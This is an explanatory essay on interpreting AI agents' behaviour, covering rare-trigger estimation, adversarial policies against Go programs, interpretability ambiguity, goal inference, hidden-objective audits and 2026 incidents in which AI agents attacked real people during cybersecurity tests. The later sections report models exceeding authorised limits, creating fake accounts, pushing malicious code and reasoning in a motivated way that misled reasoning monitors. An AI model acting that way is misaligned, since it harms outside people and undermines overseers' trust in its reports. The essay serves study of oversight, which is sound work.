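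The engineer in this example already knew to remove the supervisor. Wu and Hilton's methods find promising inputs automatically, by using the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would make the output more likely. But this is still a search, and some searches are infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take too much computation, but we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

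Methods that use the network's structure might work in such cases. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in newspaper articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit. Suppose they instead randomise the details and find three neurons that each respond to a different clue and together trigger the bad behaviour. If each neuron is active in one text in a thousand and the three seem unrelated, testers can estimate the probability of bad behaviour at one in a billion, even if nobody can write a text that activates all three.

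Wu and Hilton's structural method is much simpler. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a list of numbers (512 in the models they used) that determines the choice. The method splits each sample's list into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

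Wu and Hilton tested this on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The structural method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling beat both. They adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which helped methods that often returned zero, but an overseer wouldn't have those probabilities.

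*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned zero. The structural method never did this, but it tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. The method samples from an approximation of the model's internal activity instead of from text, and its estimates were less biased but more scattered.

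One paper found that the best estimation method depends on which errors are worse. Its own method did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, and Wu and Hilton's structural method did better when underestimates were much worse. An overseer looking for catastrophic behaviour would probably choose Wu and Hilton's method, because missing a trigger could do far more harm than investigating a false alarm.

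The best results for structure come from untrained networks. Wu and colleagues applied their cumulant method to rare outputs of random networks, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than that many samples could detect. It still beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times lower than that.

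All these experiments concern a single output, but an agent's harmful act is more likely to take many tokens and several steps. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of stages to whole responses. It pauses responses partway through and samples more continuations from those that seem to be heading for the rare event. This is closer to what an overseer needs, although it relies on sampling and reveals little about the mechanism.

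An estimate of how likely bad states are can, in principle, show that none exists. If D makes all 200 warehouse states equally likely, each has a probability of 0.5%, so showing that the total probability of bad states is below 0.5% rules them out. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive models by using a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might receive. But to rule out a single 34-token trigger this way, the estimate would have to be reliable down to one in 10^159. The methods above have been compared with known answers only down to about one in a billion, so although they can find rare triggers, they can't yet show that none exists.

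### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak play

Adversarial search instead looks for the worst case directly. Its best-known success is against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against a version that examined about 4,000 positions per move, although amateurs can beat the attacker easily. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until too late. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

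On average, KataGo played far better than any human, but the millions of games it had played against itself almost never contained the positions that the attacker used. Someone who explained KataGo's play by studying its ordinary games could have predicted nearly all its moves without ever learning about the rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

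- **Training on known weaknesses.** KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
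- **Repeated attack and defence.** The team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same search depth.
- **A different kind of network.** They trained a new program on a transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design. An attacker beat it in 78% of games.

The defences helped, but a fresh attacker trained against the nine-round version still won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a later KataGo, so it is unclear how vulnerable the current version is.

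A successful attack proves that the program has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly and the defended version looked fairly safe. The final attacker then beat all three versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

Agents for games other than Go can also be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained for a two-player fighting game with several methods meant to make them robust. A program trained to exploit them eventually won more than half its games against each one, and human players could often win by defending and timing their low kicks. Cooperative agents have similar gaps. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a cooking-game agent that scored 240 when paired with a copy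 of itself. A search designed to exclude partners that merely sabotage the game found one with whom the agent scored 4.6.

### Choosing a region by what is at stake

"Every state" may seem a useless standard for an agent on the open internet, because nobody can list its states or write down how websites and people will respond, and no verifier can handle the model. At Hilton's talk, an audience member objected that real threats would be complex and interactive, unlike a single input that triggers a single bad output. Hilton agreed that a method would have to cover a model that produces long outputs, runs programs and reads the results, and called this "scarily ambitious".

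One reply is that an overseer can choose a smaller region based on what could go wrong. The warehouse supervisor mainly needs to know that the robot never goes through the side door while carrying goods. For a language-model agent, the region might be the states in which it can transfer money or delete backups.

A verifier also reduces what the supervisor has to think of in advance. To test the robot by sampling, the supervisor has to suspect that their own absence matters. With a verifier, they only have to name the harm, and the solver searches for the circumstances that lead to it. People are probably better at listing the harms they fear than at guessing what might trigger them. The harm can also be complex if a second model can reliably judge the outputs, as in ARC's plan.

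The reply works less well when harm builds up over many steps that each look harmless, because no single state or action marks the region. And where a harm is easy to define, preventing it directly may be simpler than explaining the agent. Wu and Hilton admit that developers worried about a particular token could just filter it out, and the warehouse supervisor could likewise lock the side door.

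## When several mechanisms or goals fit the same evidence

Locking the side door would keep the goods in the warehouse, but the supervisor still wouldn't know why the robot went to the door. It might want to get outside or to stay away from the supervisor, or it might go south out of habit. Its tracks would look the same in each case. Engineers can have similar doubts about mechanisms, even when they can inspect and change any part of the network.

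### Many accounts of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether the usual tests for mechanisms pick out a single explanation. They trained a network so small that a computer could search it exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as:

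(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A full explanation consists of the steps the network takes and the neurons that carry them out. In one of two searches for such explanations, the team listed every circuit, ran each with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. On average, 536 readings per circuit fitted the neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543.

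In the other search, they started with two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

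Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with two units that back each other up, like the robot's camera and sound detectors. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the circuit with both units and leaves a tie between the two single-unit circuits. Changing one unit at a time, in the network and in each circuit, rules out every circuit except the one with both.

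### What experiments can settle

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that could carry the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism:

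average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of a false claim, and D* is the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. The team built such a case from two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs after a certain delay were identical for every input. No one could tell the networks apart from those inputs and outputs alone, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

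Researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. A typical claim was that some group of attention heads, no larger than a given size, carries the answer. Finding one such group proves that it exists, but other groups may carry the answer equally well.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found that separate groups of neurons can sometimes each change a language model's answer. The study follows up a demonstration in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". For 10 or 11 similar two-step questions in each of three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote every possible subset of them with values from the question's first step. Overwriting all 12 changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common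 could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer.

Two separate groups of neurons in the same model can therefore each cause the answer. Finding one such group doesn't show that the model needs it, or that monitoring it alone would be enough.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In large networks, information about a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in the proposed algorithm. Researchers swap them between two runs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network.

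Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.
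- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof relies on how freely the map can be chosen. Since each layer still contains all the information about the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers would then attribute the map's calculation to the network. For example, a warehouse robot that looks up each step in a memorised list could be mistaken for one that calculates the direction of its target.

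Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. They tested whether language models with random weights implemented an algorithm that solves the indirect-object task. With a complex enough map, the models matched the algorithm's predictions almost perfectly. An untrained model has no mechanism for choosing the right name, so a high score on this test can't be evidence of one.

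However, the maps had low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in their training data.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't do much computation. In the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But some small networks store information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, so linear maps may miss little in those models.

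It doesn't remove the problem, though. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one mechanism. Suppose the robot's network contains a number d, which is 1 when the battery is full and −1 when it is low, and has no effect on the route. The robot goes to the depot if another number, s, is negative and to the side door if s is positive. An engineer uses the coordinates u = d + s and v = d − s, and copies u from a run with a full battery into a run with a low one, leaving v unchanged.

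| Run | d | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, supervisor present | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Full battery, supervisor present | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Low battery, with u from the full-battery run | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The swap makes s positive, so the robot heads for the side door. A full battery appears to send the robot there, although the battery does not affect the route in normal operation.

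Anyone who watched the robot with a full battery would notice this mistake, but it is harder to spot when the false account also predicts normal behaviour correctly. *Parasite Features* gives the example of carrying the one in addition. An earlier benchmark had only partly located this step in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible linear map found a "carry" that changed the model's answers as predicted. But when the team removed the two dimensions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Those dimensions seemed to contribute little to the model's addition, unless other parts took over.

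Tighter restrictions can guarantee a unique answer. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to a trained agent's actions and look for a single summary of its states and actions that accounts for the effect on total reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if an exact summary exists, it is the only one of its form, apart from its scale and starting point. The summary explains why the agent succeeds or fails, which is useful for debugging a robot that plays table tennis, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its actions.

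### Counting equivalent accounts as one

Another reply is that many of the rival accounts describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence, using prompts with rarer or more common words. The circuits were apparently many versions of one mechanism, although they looked specialised for the words used to find them. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the team trained small models to follow two different rules, the same tests did detect that difference.

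*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks share a mechanism without first explaining either. The method changes parts of one network that are irrelevant to the task, which gives variants with the same mechanism. If the second network's internal activity resembles that of the variants about as closely as the first network's does, the two networks probably share a mechanism.

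They tried this on 600 small networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. Networks that used different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with those that counted. On the indirect-object task, models compared with others in the same family scored 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, but comparisons between the families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A method like this could let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a larger one, but they would still have to work out what the shared mechanism is.

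### Accepting several accounts

Sometimes the accounts conflict, as the two formulas for XOR do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if each account lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

Geiger and colleagues defend a version of this view. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since such a map would in principle give engineers perfect control, but they add that a good explanation should also predict cases beyond those used to find it. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work with arrows. The maps that failed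 on unfamiliar names would fail a test like this.

This seems the right standard for an overseer, who worries most about untested situations. When two accounts fit all the evidence, the standard also suggests trying a state or an intervention for which they make different predictions.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

The same ambiguity affects goals. In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually specifies the goal, and very different functions can make the same policy the best one. Here are two for a robot whose run ends at the depot:

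Reward A: 1 point for reaching the depot, and 0 for everything else.

Reward B: −1 point for every step until the run ends.

If later points count for slightly less than earlier ones, the shortest route to the depot is best under both rewards. A perfect delivery record therefore can't show which reward the robot is pursuing.

It gets worse if the agent might be bad at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. At least three pairs would produce a robot that always goes to the depot:

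- It wants to reach the depot and chooses the best action.
- It wants to avoid the depot and chooses the worst action.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Simplicity doesn't identify the right pair, because the second differs from the first only by two changes of sign, and the third takes no more to describe than the rule itself. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) presents this result. To infer what an agent wants, people need some assumption about how well it plans, and they can't get that assumption from its behaviour.

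People make such assumptions all the time, and they are often reasonable. A robot that finds its way around every new obstacle on the route to the depot is unlikely to be trying to avoid the depot. But an overseer who relies on such an assumption should state it, because the conclusion depends on it as well as on the robot's record.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. The hypotheses "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end of the level" predict the same behaviour in all of these levels.

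Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It was pursuing something other than what its designers had rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

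Even when a test moves the coin, an agent may get it without having it as a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of the standard agent's coins may have been on its route. The paper's own agent, which had continued to learn in the new levels without seeing any rewards, turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Turning back for a coin is better evidence of a goal than picking one up along the way.

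### The mouse and the cheese

Di Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the inside of this network. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so neither goal alone explained its behaviour.

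Researchers found eleven channels in the network, grids of numbers laid over the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these channels, they could send the mouse towards places they chose, although this worked better for some places than others. The network's representation of the cheese's position is therefore partly separate from the mechanism that finds a route, and the network can use that mechanism to reach a different target.

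This is stronger evidence of a goal than a record of where the mouse went. An engineer who knows about the channels can predict what will happen if something else activates them. But the channels are only part of the explanation, because they don't show why the mouse sometimes prefers the corner.

### What a goal adds to a policy

A claim about an agent's goal predicts how its actions will change when its circumstances or available means change, including in states nobody has observed.

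Suppose a robot that plans well for reward A and one that plans well for reward B behave identically until someone installs a button beside their route that ends the run immediately. The first robot would ignore the button, because pressing it would lose the point for reaching the depot. The second would press it to avoid the penalty for more steps.

Changing the available means can also distinguish a goal from a habit. If the supervisor locks the side door and leaves, a robot that wants to get outside should look for another exit, while one that only has a habit of stepping south will keep pushing against the door. A robot that only wants to be away from the supervisor should do neither, because the supervisor has already left.

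In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict from what the parts are built to do. Someone playing against a chess program does best to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves, and can do so without knowing its code. For Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and no further inner fact is needed.

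On this view, the robot's goal is whichever one best predicts what it does. That is a sensible standard, but as with fidelity, which goal predicts best depends on which states we count.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have turned Dennett's idea into mathematics. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg describe a system either as an agent, by what it tries to achieve, or as a device, by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. They then use probability theory to calculate which kind of description better accounts for the system's behaviour.

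MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. In simplified form, the score is

average of log₂[ p(a|s, goal) / (1/number of actions) ]

where p(a|s, goal) is the probability of the observed action for an agent that pursues the goal, with its degree of competence chosen to fit the data as well as possible. The warehouse robot has four actions. If a goal singles out the right step every time, it scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits per step. If it narrows the choice to two equally good steps, it scores 1 bit. A robot that moves at random scores 0 for every goal.

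This measure lets people compare goals, but several goals may get the same score, as rewards A and B would on a log of deliveries. The result also depends on which goals the observer includes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score can still be useful when everyone agrees on the candidate goals and the test states.

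### Tests on language-model agents

The developer or user of a language model usually states a goal in the prompt, so one can ask how seriously the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates this from ability by testing a model on subtasks, then comparing its result on the whole task with what the abilities it showed should allow. In one kind of task, the model can take repeated measurements to get an accurate estimate. A model that can do this but stops early scores lower for goal-directedness than a weaker model that does everything it can. Most of the models tested, all now superseded, did not make full use of their abilities.

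The comparison is useful because an ordinary benchmark would not distinguish between the two kinds of failure. A model might score low because it was careless or because it was pursuing something else. A high score doesn't rule out a second goal either, because the warehouse robot would get full marks for deliveries whenever the supervisor was there.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence. The researchers compare an agent's actions with the best possible ones, then change the environment in controlled ways and add tasks with several goals, some of them only implied. They also probe the agent's activations for relevant information.

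Behavioural and internal evidence each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Changing the environment can distinguish between goals that fit the original behaviour equally well, as moving the coin did, and internal evidence can suggest which changes to try. But a probe can find information that the agent never uses, so researchers also need interventions like the edits to the mouse's network. A test built around the goal in the prompt may also miss a goal that the prompt didn't specify.

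### What a full policy would leave open

Even if the supervisor had a correct account of the robot's action in every tested state, the robot's goal would still be uncertain, because "reach the depot" and "reach the depot when watched" could both fit those actions.

Now suppose the account covered every state the robot could face, including locked doors, buttons that end the run and lights that fail while the supervisor is present. We could then use it to answer any question about the robot's conduct. We could even tell the robot with the errand from the one with the faulty camera, because if the lights failed while the supervisor was there, the first would head for the depot and the second for the side door.

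Even this account might not settle the robot's purpose. A robot that aims to reach the depot and plans well takes the same step in every state as one that aims to avoid the depot but always chooses the worst action for that goal. The difference has no practical effect as long as the policy stays the same. But if engineers improved the robot's planning, the first robot would still go to the depot and the second would start to avoid it. The supervisor's account describes the policy before the upgrade, so it could not predict which would happen.

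## What audits and incident investigations have established

Nobody has an account of a language-model agent that covers every state it could face. People who have had to explain such an agent's conduct have worked with much less. Some were looking for an objective that colleagues had planted in a model, and others were using an agent's records to explain why it had done something nobody asked for.

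### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The training began with documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general objective of writing whatever reward models would score highly, rather than just a set of habits. The model did not disclose this objective when asked.

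Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the data and looked inside the network with sparse autoencoders. Because they used these methods together, the result doesn't show how much the evidence from inside the network contributed. The training data was also unusually informative, since it described the flaws in plain English. An objective that arose by accident might not appear in the data at all.

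Teams could win by stating the model's goal, without finding the mechanism that adds the chocolate. A statement of the goal predicts what the model will do with a new recipe, but it doesn't describe that mechanism.

Anthropic later gave the same search to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in about 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't admit to. Its AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the investigator reach the right answer. Anthropic has released an open-source copy of the 2025 model and has described training language models to answer questions about their own activations.

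### An attack during a test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. Agents in a routine cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see everything they could do. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the technical report, which lists 19 such cases in 122 attempts at two tasks.

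Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

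In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. The record of a single run fits two explanations. Mythos 5 might have mistaken real people for part of the exercise, or it might have attacked them whether or not they were real.

### Replaying the run with different information

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, separated these explanations by changing what the model knew. During a long task, an agent's context fills up, so the software around it periodically has the model write a summary of its work, which replaces the older text. The researchers produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they did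 two things with each edited summary:

- They let Mythos 5 carry on with the task for up to 50 turns, while another system simulated the responses of the outside world.
- They asked a separate copy of Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

After about four edits, the copy that answered questions said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. The copy that continued the task attacked in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

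The attacks did not become rarer as the answers changed, which is good causal evidence against the more innocent account, that mistaken identity was the whole explanation. It is much less informative about what the right explanation is. A copy in the middle of a task may never consider harm, even though a copy that stops to answer a question has to. In the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model.

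The experiment also tested whether the model's own answers predicted its actions. An overseer who asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was harmful, and took "yes" to mean that it would stop, would usually have been wrong. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said the attack would do harm. But the result depended on the wording of the question. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

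### Errors that all point the same way

Mythos 5 often gave reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and many of them were bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason and found that Mythos 5 gave more of them than any of the other six models they examined.

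Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning would presumably produce errors in both directions, and a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, because less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons. They therefore call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that allows it to continue.

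Errors that all point the same way could also come from the model's prior expectations. Cybersecurity exercises are usually simulated, so a model that starts out expecting a simulation will tend to misread ambiguous evidence as supporting that, whatever its goals. The replays are evidence against this being the full explanation, since the attacks continued when the answers changed. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias comes from a drive to complete assigned tasks, but they say that this is difficult to analyse and that their evidence about the bias's origin is indirect.

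To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a cybersecurity task and could reach people unconnected to it. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, which suggests the rate would rise if the attack were easier. When Sol and Astra held back, they mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

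### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real systems during several cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration let them reach the open internet. In July 2026, the company reported that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. The evidence for that belief was the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the targets as simulated.

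In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements. The most serious case again involved Mythos 5, which had published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. The investigators showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly judged the evidence to be from real systems in only about 1% of its steps.

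That contrast overstates the bias somewhat. The original model had been told it was in a simulation, and anyone who trusted that would have read unclear evidence differently from someone who hadn't been told. The replays are more convincing. Investigators returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the signs. Since its conduct hardly changed when its stated belief did, that belief can't have been the main control on its conduct.

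The belief did affect Mythos 5's behavior in the most extreme case. When the preceding output included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The position of a warning also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems the task allowed was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. This may help explain why the model was so hard to stop in the AISI replays, which put their information in a summary of past work. The comparison is loose because the two sets of replays start from different incidents.

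Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the run. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, most of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When investigators asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it replied in 56% of cases that everything was simulated, and it stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

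Some of those answers must have been untrue as reports of what the model believed, since they contradict one another. That isn't enough to call the conduct deceptive, because the investigators found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it never tried to hide what it had done. But its reasoning could still mislead an overseer. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

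### Similar conduct from different causes

Two of the other incidents looked much like this one from the outside, but the replays gave different explanations for them.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. Asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. Asked whether it had permission to enter the company's systems, it said yes 75% of the time. This suggests a model that was wrong about its permission and right about the target, and the investigators tested that by changing one thing at a time:

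| Added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

This is the clearest causal explanation in either investigation. The model's conduct changed when the investigators changed its apparent permission, but not when they changed the rival variable. The test resembles the one on the warehouse robot's supervisor unit, except that the investigators changed the text the model read and never located the permission variable inside the network. The explanation doesn't excuse the model, which hardly ever checked whether it had permission. When the investigators asked who had granted it, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not authorised.

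An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked the neighbours of a target that had shut down, then stopped when it came across the name of a real company. The obvious explanation is that it realised the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when investigators replaced the name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

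The explanation identifies a real cause, but anyone who used it to predict what the model would do at that moment would have been wrong about 17 times out of 18. An explanation of a single action can be true and still reveal very little about the policy. Only the replays showed how unlikely the model was to stop, and that the original run was lucky.

Giving a model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty might prevent similar incidents. When the instructions offered this option, the research model took it in every replay that began soon after its target shut down.

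### What the activations added

Anthropic also examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a network's activations into a paragraph of English, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In the run where Mythos 5 published the package, it described the environment as simulated in 234 steps. For 44 of those steps (19%), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

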